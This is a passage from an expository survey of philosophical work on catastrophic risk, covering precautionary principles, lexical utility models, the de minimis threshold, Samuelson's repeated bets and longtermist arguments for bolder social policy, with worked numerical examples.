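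Even with a threshold, it might be reasonable to risk catastrophe when things are already bad and the possible gain is huge. Stefánsson therefore suggests "distance continuity", under which some gamble between a catastrophe and a better prize is exactly as good as a given non-catastrophic outcome if and only if the prize is far enough above that outcome. His example has ten outcomes, ranked from O₁ (the worst) to O₁₀ (the best). Only O₁ is catastrophic, and the required distance is seven steps. The chooser would then swap O₂ for some gamble between O₁ and O₉ or O₁₀, and O₃ for some gamble between O₁ and O₁₀. She would never risk catastrophe if she already had O₄ or better.

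Rabinowicz doubted that people who reject continuity would accept this. They may think any chance of catastrophe is worse than a good enough status quo, however large the possible improvement. Stefánsson finds that view too extreme. The disagreement is hard to see in his example because O₃ is close to the bottom. If the required distance were three steps, the chooser would give up even O₇ for some gamble between O₁ and O₁₀.

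### Precaution and transitivity

The precautionary principle tells a decision-maker to avoid options that might cause catastrophe, even when the science is uncertain. Under a well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers this close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty. He examines a stricter rule that Martin Peterson formulated in 2006. Suppose that two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, each with a non-negligible probability. If one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe, the rule requires us to prefer the other, whatever else the options offer.

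The word "sufficiently" lets the decision-maker ignore small differences in risk. Without it, the slightest increase in risk could outweigh any benefit. Most defenders of precaution also accept some trade-offs. Stefánsson's example is research on artificial intelligence. Most people support it for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better diagnoses, although it plausibly makes some catastrophes more likely. He proves that nobody can follow Peterson's rule and accept such trade-offs without violating transitivity.

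Suppose the rule allows us to overlook differences in risk of less than 1 percentage point. Options W, X, Y and Z carry risks of catastrophe of 1%, 1.4%, 1.8% and 2.2%, and each option after W brings enough extra benefit to make up for the 0.4 points of risk it adds. Then X is at least as good as W, Y at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y. By transitivity, Z is at least as good as W. But the risk from Z is 1.2 points higher than the risk from W, so the rule requires us to prefer W.

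The percentages are only illustrative, because the rule needs only comparative likelihoods, not exact probabilities. The proof also assumes that a catastrophe can always become likely enough to trigger the rule, unless it is almost certain already. Defenders of the rule can hardly deny this assumption, since the rule would otherwise never apply.

Peterson had already proved a similar result, but critics attacked its assumptions. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, objected to the assumption that a benefit can exactly offset a higher risk. He argued that any exact balance is arbitrary if we can sort outcomes only into rough classes such as "good" and "excellent", and evidence into classes such as "minimal" and "strong". Stefánsson's proof avoids this objection because it requires only that some benefit be large enough to at least offset the higher risk.

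Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely catastrophe for each option, and that its results can depend on how we divide the possible states of the world. Stefánsson replies that he needs the rule only for simple cases with one possible catastrophe per option, and that an unacceptable implication in those cases also counts against any general principle that has it. He adds that even Savage's version of expected utility theory can give different results when the states are divided differently.

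Boyer-Kassem also pointed out that the framework leaves out conscious unawareness. Stefánsson accepted this limit, but noted that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for such situations. The concession matters because regulators apply the precautionary principle to new technologies, whose effects are often hard to foresee. In *Comment* (2019), Boyer-Kassem later challenged the scope of Stefánsson's results, using arguments from the theory of how groups should combine individual judgements.

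Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is that avoiding catastrophe may be incommensurable in value with ordinary benefits. Stefánsson answers that incommensurable goods can often still be compared. Suppose we could measure the freedom and pleasure in a life on scales from 1 to 10. There may be no fact about whether a life with 4 units of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 of pleasure and 2 of freedom may be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom. The proof needs only comparisons like this last one.

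Boyer-Kassem seems to have in mind the stronger claim that no ordinary benefit can ever make up for a higher likelihood of catastrophe, which would block the proof. Stefánsson calls this view too implausible to deserve serious discussion. That is rather hasty, since a strict follower of Bostrom's rule holds it about existential catastrophe. Stefánsson's result is a problem for moderates, who want to overlook small differences in risk and also accept trade-offs. Steel told Stefánsson that he takes the result to show which principles a defender of precaution must reject.

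Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) extends Peterson's results to people who cannot rank every pair of options. Its main theorem assumes only that in at least one case it is acceptable to choose an option that is sufficiently more likely to cause catastrophe, but anyone who follows the rule already denies this. Stefánsson's argument is a stronger challenge to them because it combines small increases in risk, which they may be willing to accept, into a large one.

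### Risky choices between incommensurable outcomes

It is tempting to think that two risky options must be incommensurable if their outcomes are incommensurable however things turn out. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, argues that this is often false. He adapts a problem from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A traveller considers trips to the Galápagos Islands and to Peru. Neither trip is better and they are not equally good, and a small discount on one of them does not change this. The toss of a fair coin determines the destination:

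| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Galápagos with discount | Peru with discount |
| Y | Peru | Galápagos |
| Z | Galápagos | Peru |

Whichever way the coin lands, X's outcome is not better than Y's. But Y and Z are equally good, because they differ only in which equally likely result leads to which trip. X is better than Z, because it adds a discount either way, so X is also better than Y.

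Rabinowicz explains this by analysing "better" as "what one ought to prefer". The traveller may prefer either destination. If she prefers the Galápagos even without the discount, then on heads X gives her the best of the four trips instead of the worst. On tails it gives her the third best instead of the second best, a smaller loss. If she prefers Peru, the same is true with heads and tails reversed. Every complete ranking she may adopt therefore favours X.

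Rabinowicz does not apply this to catastrophe, but if he is right, a defender of precaution cannot conclude that two policies are incommensurable just because their outcomes are. His argument relies on equal probabilities, and it does not cover outcomes between which neither preference nor indifference is permissible. His tentative example is a choice between the painful death of one's mother and that of one's father. In such cases, it still seems that swapping outcomes between equally likely events should make no difference, and also that options must be incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable whichever event occurs. These principles conflict, and Rabinowicz says he does not know how to resolve the paradox.

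### Putting catastrophe first

Defenders of precaution can avoid Stefánsson's result by rejecting the trade-offs. Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches do this in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021), where they give the avoidance of catastrophe lexical priority. Their model has two utility functions. The first, u₁, is −1 if a catastrophe occurs and 0 if not, and the second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. We should choose B over A if

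EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or
EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A)

Since EU₁ is the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign, the rule is to minimise that probability and use ordinary benefits only to break ties. If A carries a 1% risk and B a 0.9% risk, we should choose B even if A is a thousand times better in every other way. When the catastrophe is human extinction, the model implies Bostrom's rule. The model violates continuity but satisfies every other axiom of expected utility theory, including transitivity. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to several possible catastrophes. If these are equally bad and can occur together, the decision-maker should minimise their expected number.

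Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that this model runs into problems when catastrophe is a matter of degree. Suppose that early in a pandemic, a government is deciding whether to lock down, and it regards 5,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 4,999, and the government is about to stay open for the sake of the economy. Then another expert, whom everyone considers the least reliable, predicts 5,000. Since there is some chance that he is right, according to the model no economic gain, however large, could now justify staying open.

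One additional patient has changed the policy. A defender could reply that hospitals may have room for exactly 4,999 patients. Stefánsson grants that exceeding their capacity matters, but says that only one patient would go without intensive care as a result. On average, each patient has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that person, and he does not think this can justify such a drastic change in policy.

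The obvious remedy, making the threshold vague so that one patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, can make our choices cyclic, although the model was supposed to guarantee transitivity. In a series of policies that each add one patient and a larger economic gain, we should choose each policy over the one before if the gains are large enough. But the number of patients under the last policy is clearly catastrophic, so we should choose the first policy over the last.

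One could reply that in borderline cases it is indeterminate which policy we should choose. If this means we may choose either, the model permits a cycle of choices. If it means we may choose neither, the government may neither lock down nor stay open. The model therefore either makes a trivial difference decisive, permits cycles, or forbids every option. The argument resembles Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's point about the heap, and their own solution also needs a boundary between similar outcomes.

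Stefánsson exempts truly binary catastrophes from this version of the trilemma. His examples are human extinction, the collapse of an ecosystem and the crossing of a climatic tipping point. Almost going extinct may differ in kind from going extinct, in which case no series of small steps connects them. He grants this only for the sake of argument. If extinction is bad because fewer people will ever live, its badness may be a matter of degree.

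A second version of the trilemma applies even to binary catastrophes, because probabilities come in degrees too. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, even though it could not be completely certain that the collider was safe. Under the lexical model, however, CERN should have cancelled the experiment, whatever its benefits, if the critics' arguments deserved even a tiny degree of belief and cancelling carried no such risk.

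Ignoring risks below some probability threshold only moves the problem to that threshold. One more dissenting professor could push the risk just over it and make all further benefits irrelevant. If the threshold is vague, a series of offers, each with a higher national income and a slightly higher risk of extinction, again leads to cycles or paralysis.

Stefánsson admits that this version should not surprise people who like the lexical model, and he suspects that its authors would accept that tiny differences in probability can be decisive. But in practice, if most policies slightly raise or lower the probability of extinction, exact ties will be rare and ordinary benefits will hardly ever affect a decision.

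Bartha and DesRoches also defend their model on the pragmatic ground that, in an urgent decision, the probabilities and utilities may be too unclear for an expected utility calculation. Steel and Bartha add that the model may be a good enough approximation and give better results than a theory that demands precise probabilities. Stefánsson agrees that this may often be true, and notes that his own examples assume unrealistically exact predictions. But if the model is only an approximation, its practical success does not show that catastrophe really outweighs every ordinary gain.

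Stewart discusses a rule that reverses the order, putting trade-offs before caution. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that maximise expected utility for at least one probability in the range she considers possible. She then applies the maxmin rule to those options. In the earlier example, where the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 0.2, she keeps the policy that costs 160 because it is best if the probability is 0.2. She then adopts it, as the maxmin chooser did. If the policy costs 250, she discards it at the first step because doing nothing is better even at 0.2. Under the lexical model, she would adopt it whatever it cost.

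## Small risks, repeated gambles and the long term

Almost every policy carries some tiny risk of disaster, and a government that examined all of these risks would never finish. According to the de minimis principle, it may ignore risks below some threshold of probability, or at least treat them as a different kind of risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how we should choose should not include such a threshold. Their main objection is that individually small risks can add up to a large one.

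Suppose a regulator ignores any risk of death below 1 in 1,000, and a country uses 1,000 products, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. She ignores all of them, even though the chance that at least one kills someone is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 100,000 such products, a death is practically certain, but she would still ignore each risk, following a principle meant for risks that will make no difference.

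She could instead apply the threshold to all the risks together. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that no real regulator can do this. To assess one new chemical, she would have to consider its long-run effects on the whole population, along with every other chemical that she and her successors may approve. Much of the principle's appeal was that it saved her effort, and it would no longer do so.

This half of their argument is weaker. The regulator could set a limit for the total risk, say 1%, and divide it by a rough estimate of how many similar risks she will face. If there are 1,000, each must stay below about 1 in 100,000. She wouldn't need to forecast every future chemical to make that estimate. But she would have to lower the threshold for each risk whenever the number of risks rose, so the threshold would only be a way of rationing the total, and small risks would still count.

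### The search for a better threshold

Any particular number looks arbitrary, so one alternative proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish scientifically whether the harm occurred. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined three substances, each of which raises the chance of death by half a percentage point. The first raises it from almost 0, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises it from 1%, so statisticians can tell that about 5 deaths in 15 are due to the substance, but not which 5. The third raises it from 10%, so the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation. The added risk is the same each time, so it is hard to see why we should ignore only the last.

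Martin Peterson preferred a vague threshold, and thought nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether the risk is negligible depends on how many people face it. In a population of 10²⁰, such a risk would kill about 100 million people.

They also object to ignoring small risks completely. In their example, a risk analyst must rank two playground paints by their health risks alone, and the paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If she ignores that risk, she must rank the paints as equally good, although the safer paint is never worse and might be better.

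Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, responded that the debate had mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and considered approaches that also emphasise uncertainty. For example, a regulator might ignore a risk only if its probability is low and she has good evidence for that estimate. Stefánsson and Lundgren replied the same year in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* They had already argued in their 2020 article that the same problems arise under this kind of proposal wherever the evidence is good enough for a threshold to apply. Good evidence that each of 1,000 products has a risk of 1 in 10,000 does not reduce their total risk.

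The philosopher Martin Smith would replace improbability with abnormality, which he measures by how much special explanation an outcome would need. If a bus takes twice as long as usual, something must have gone wrong, but a strong poker hand needs no explanation. In Smith's example, a house may contain either of two kinds of asbestos, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. If risks below 1 in 15,000 may be ignored, the owner may ignore each kind separately but not the combined risk of 1 in 10,000. By Smith's measure, finding asbestos of either kind is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal kind, so the verdict does not depend on how the owner divides the risk.

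Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that abnormal outcomes can be common, cheap to prevent or very severe. For example, an extreme level of the radioactive gas radon in a building is both more abnormal and more dangerous than a moderate level. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that abnormality depends on the evidence. If someone knows only that radon levels are usually low, a high level would need no special explanation. If the building materials had passed thorough tests, a high level would be puzzling, and the owner could ignore the possibility. Smith would use expected utility to break ties, which favours the safer paint.

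Smith also denies that severe outcomes must always count. A shopper choosing between two routes is very slightly more likely on one of them to crash into a diplomat's car and so set off a nuclear war. In an expected utility calculation, that possibility could outweigh the prices and the distance, but he thinks she may leave it out. This is a good reason to want some threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson did not examine such positive arguments in 2020, because they thought the principle's flaws were severe enough to reject it regardless. But the feature that solves the asbestos problem makes the problem of many small risks worse. If a death from any one of the 100,000 products would be abnormal, a death from at least one of them is no less abnormal, so Smith's theory permits the regulator to ignore it even though it is practically certain.

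### Approving chemicals one by one

A precautionary principle with a fixed threshold has a similar problem, though it avoids the violation of transitivity that Stefánsson found in Peterson's version. Under this principle, if one option's risk of catastrophe is above the threshold and another's is not, we should prefer the second, whatever else they offer. Below the threshold, ordinary benefits can make up for a higher risk.

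Suppose the threshold is 1% and three farm chemicals each carry an independent 0.4% risk of the same environmental catastrophe. Each brings benefits large enough to justify its own risk, so a planner who considers them one at a time approves all three. Together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so she must reject them if she considers them as a set.

Stefánsson thinks a good rule for public policy should not allow this. If someone would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, she should prefer Boston for the whole year. He applies this condition only to choices whose parts do not affect each other. A person may reasonably prefer to have a few drinks on any given evening and still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening, because the harm builds up. This exception does not apply to the planner if the chemicals do not interact. To be sure of avoiding the conflict, she would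 have to decide once and for all about every chemical for which a farmer might ever seek approval. She could also avoid it by changing the threshold from case to case, but Stefánsson doubts that such a flexible rule could give any guidance.

An expected utility maximiser does not have this problem when the benefits and harms of the chemicals simply add up, because chemicals that are worth approving separately are then also worth approving together. But she has to take every small risk into account.

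Arrhenius wants climate policy to take unlikely catastrophes into account too. In his 2026 lecture, as reported by the Institute for Futures Studies, he complained that climate models and economic analyses focus too much on likely outcomes. He wants an open discussion of which risks we are willing to take and which are unacceptable. He also rejected the idea that talking about unlikely catastrophes frightens people into doing nothing. In a study at the institute of about 9,000 people in 14 countries, only 3% of the most worried had low support for climate measures, compared with 41% of the least worried. This correlation does not establish how people would respond to a new warning.

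Arrhenius compared climate policy to fire insurance, which works partly because an insurer covers many houses and fires in different houses are mostly independent. Nobody can spread the risk to the climate this way, because there is only one climate. But the risks of many ordinary policies are more like the risks to the insurer's houses, and considering such risks together can be a reason to accept more of them.

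### Samuelson's colleague

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. Samuelson proved that these preferences violate expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the 100 bets. After 99 bets he would refuse the hundredth, however the others had gone, so 99 bets are better for him than 100. By the same reasoning 98 are better than 99, and so on, so he should prefer no bets to 100.

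Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, considers the colleague's preferences rationally permissible. This is hard to reconcile with his objection to the fixed threshold. The colleague prefers to refuse each bet on its own but to accept the whole series, and the bets do not affect each other, so he seems to violate the condition that Stefánsson imposes on rules for public policy.

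In the article, Stefánsson asks what the colleague should do if the bets come one at a time and he learns each result before the next offer. Stefánsson argues that the colleague cannot solve the problem by thinking of the long run and accepting every bet, because a person can choose only for his present self. For example, someone who orders a vegan dish for a conference dinner in two weeks makes it awkward to eat anything else that night, but he has not yet chosen to eat it.

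We can think of the colleague as a series of 100 selves, each of whom decides about one bet. The first self would accept if it knew that the others would too. But the last self has no further bets to come, so it refuses, whatever the others did. The 99th self foresees this. Its own bet is then the last that anyone might accept, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier self, back to the first. The colleague therefore accepts no bets, although he would rather accept all 100. Stefánsson compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individually rational people together ruin a shared resource.

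The backward reasoning requires the colleague to know which bet is the last. Stefánsson later noted that it fails if the colleague never believes that he has reached the last one.

The colleague could escape by buying all the bets as a package, or by paying someone to take away his option of refusing, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen and Buchak, think he needs no such constraint because he can be a resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan even when he would prefer to do something else at the time. Stefánsson replies that it is never rational to act against what one truly prefers at the moment of choice. He adds that if resolve were rational between a person's selves at different times, it should also be rational between strangers in a prisoner's dilemma. Few philosophers accept that, because each stranger does better by cheating whatever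 the other does.

A defender of resolute choice could say that people have reasons to stick to their own plans that they do not have to stick to a stranger's. Stefánsson grants that the relationships differ but thinks the difference is irrelevant, because no self can choose for another in either case. Governments can often avoid the dispute by binding themselves by law. Many parliaments, for instance, have made it illegal for themselves to interfere with the central bank's interest rate.

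### Two arguments for bolder policies

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson applies this reasoning to a social planner. The chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics of the idea that we should give great weight to the distant future. Stefánsson uses "longtermism" more broadly, for the claim that a social planner should take the long-term perspective. He argues that a planner who does so should usually take more risks with ordinary policies.

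The planner faces policies that each have an even chance of costing society 1 unit of wellbeing or bringing it 2. She is risk averse, with the rank-dependent utility and the function r(x) = x² used earlier, so a single such gamble is worth −0.25 to her and she refuses it. Three independent gambles can bring −3, 0, 3 or 6 units. The chance of at least 0 is 7/8, of at least 3 is 1/2 and of 6 is 1/8, so the three together are worth

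−3 + 3 × (7/8)² + 3 × (1/2)² + 3 × (1/8)² ≈ 0.094

and she accepts them. Stefánsson also considers a loss-averse planner, who maximises expected value but counts any loss of total wellbeing three times.

| Gambles | Value if risk averse | Value if loss averse |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Two, independent | −0.125 | 0 |
| Three, independent | 0.094 | 0.75 |
| Three, perfectly correlated | −0.75 | −1.5 |

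In the last row the gambles all succeed or all fail, so they amount to a single gamble three times as large, and both planners refuse it. (Stefánsson's preprint mistakenly gives −6 for the loss-averse planner.) If two gambles always have opposite outcomes, together they bring a certain gain of 1, and both planners accept.

Since policies come up one after another, this argument faces the problem of the tragedy of the risk averse. The argument works only if taking the long-term perspective means deciding at the start to accept such gambles and sticking to that decision. Stefánsson is not sure that longtermism implies this.

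His second argument needs no such resolve. It considers a single gamble together with risks that society will face whatever the planner does. Suppose she expects total wellbeing over the coming period to be 100, but thinks it could be much lower or higher:

| Total wellbeing | −5 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

To the risk-averse planner, this future is worth

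−5 + 5 × 0.95² + 100 × 0.75² + 100 × 0.25² + 5 × 0.05² ≈ 62.03

If she takes the gamble, each outcome splits into two, one with 2 units more and one with 1 unit less. The same calculation then gives 62.27, so she accepts. The gamble was worth −0.25 on its own, but now it adds about 0.25. When she considered it alone, a loss was the worst thing that could happen, so her caution gave it extra weight. Here, a loss in a good future, which leaves 199, is still far better than a win in a bad one, which leaves 2, so most of her caution concerns how the future will go rather than the gamble.

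She accepts the gamble only because she is uncertain about the future. If she were sure that total wellbeing would be 100, accepting would be worth 99 + 3 × 0.25 = 99.75, and she would refuse. The loss-averse planner would accept even then if she measured losses from a present level of 0, because 99 is still a gain. She would refuse if she expected the future to be exactly as good as the present.

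Stefánsson credits Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg with the idea behind this argument. The argument also limits how much risk aversion can matter in practice, because governments always face other risks when they make a choice. A risk-averse planner who takes those risks into account may often make small decisions much as an expected utility maximiser would.

### Which policies qualify

The first argument requires the policies to succeed or fail more or less independently. Lifting Covid restrictions in preschools and lifting them in high schools do not meet this condition, because if one goes badly, the other probably will too. Raising the top rate of tax and legalising recreational drugs are probably independent enough. But a government often tries a policy partly to learn from it, and the more it can learn about other policies from one experiment, the less independent those policies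 are.

The planner must also be able to stop a policy that does harm. In Stefánsson's example, legalising drugs is equally likely to lower each generation's wellbeing by 100 units or raise it by 200. For one generation, the risk-averse planner values the policy at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so she rejects it. Over ten generations, if the policy is stopped after the first when it does harm, the possible outcomes are a loss of 100 or a gain of 2,000. She values this at −100 + 0.25 × 2,100 = 425, so she accepts. If nobody can stop the policy, the possible loss is 1,000 and its value falls to −1,000 + 0.25 × 3,000 = −250, so the longer horizon makes it look worse.

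Stefánsson bases his warning on Sweden's school reform. In the 1990s, Sweden allowed anyone who met minimal criteria to open a school at the state's expense, and let parents choose between schools. According to Stefánsson, most experts now think the reform did more harm than good. Results in international tests fell and the gaps between pupils grew. Most Swedes wanted to cap the dividends of school companies, but the private share kept growing and attempts to impose a cap mostly failed, in part because the companies lobbied against them. The fall in test results alone does not show that the reform was to blame. But the lobbying shows how a policy can create a group with the money and motive to keep it going, whether or not it works, and companies that sold legal drugs might likewise lobby to keep them legal.

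### Extinction and the longer horizon

Neither argument covers gambles that could end in catastrophe. A series of favourable gambles is attractive only if society can lose one and still take the rest, and a promising future is a reason to take a gamble only if the gamble does not threaten that future. When the risk is extinction, a longer horizon makes the planner more cautious.

Stefánsson imagines a planner who expects a series of the usual gambles and is now offered a different one, with an even chance of gaining 2 units or of "extinction", after which no more gambles are possible. If she looks only two gambles ahead, she would lose nothing through extinction, because two of the usual gambles are worth −0.125 to her and she would refuse them. The new gamble is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so she takes it. If she looks 100 gambles ahead, the series is worth about 41.5 to her. Taking the extinction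 gamble first would reduce this to about 10.9, so she refuses. The example assumes that she would accept the later gambles when they came. If she would refuse each of them, she would again have nothing to lose, but a real society has much to lose besides future gambles.

A planner who adopts a longer horizon should therefore become bolder about reversible reforms and more careful about extinction. It does not follow that preventing extinction should be her first priority. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger longtermism, on which the value of our options depends mostly on their effects on the far future. If that is right, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction may outweigh large benefits to people now alive. Stefánsson thinks their view implies his, but his arguments require looking only slightly beyond the present, and they leave open how much the far future matters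 compared with today.

They also assume that the future will be good if humanity survives. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an argument that caution makes preventing extinction less desirable. It starts from a premise like the one Buchak and Stefánsson used behind the veil of ignorance, that we should be cautious on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk we do not know. This includes future people, and humanity's survival carries serious risks of its own. Mogensen raises objections to the argument, but the rank-dependent formula shows how it could work. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, and extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of survival is 40, but its value to the risk-averse planner is −100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2, slightly worse than extinction. If the chance of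 the good future were 75%, the value of survival would be 12.5, and she would want humanity to survive.
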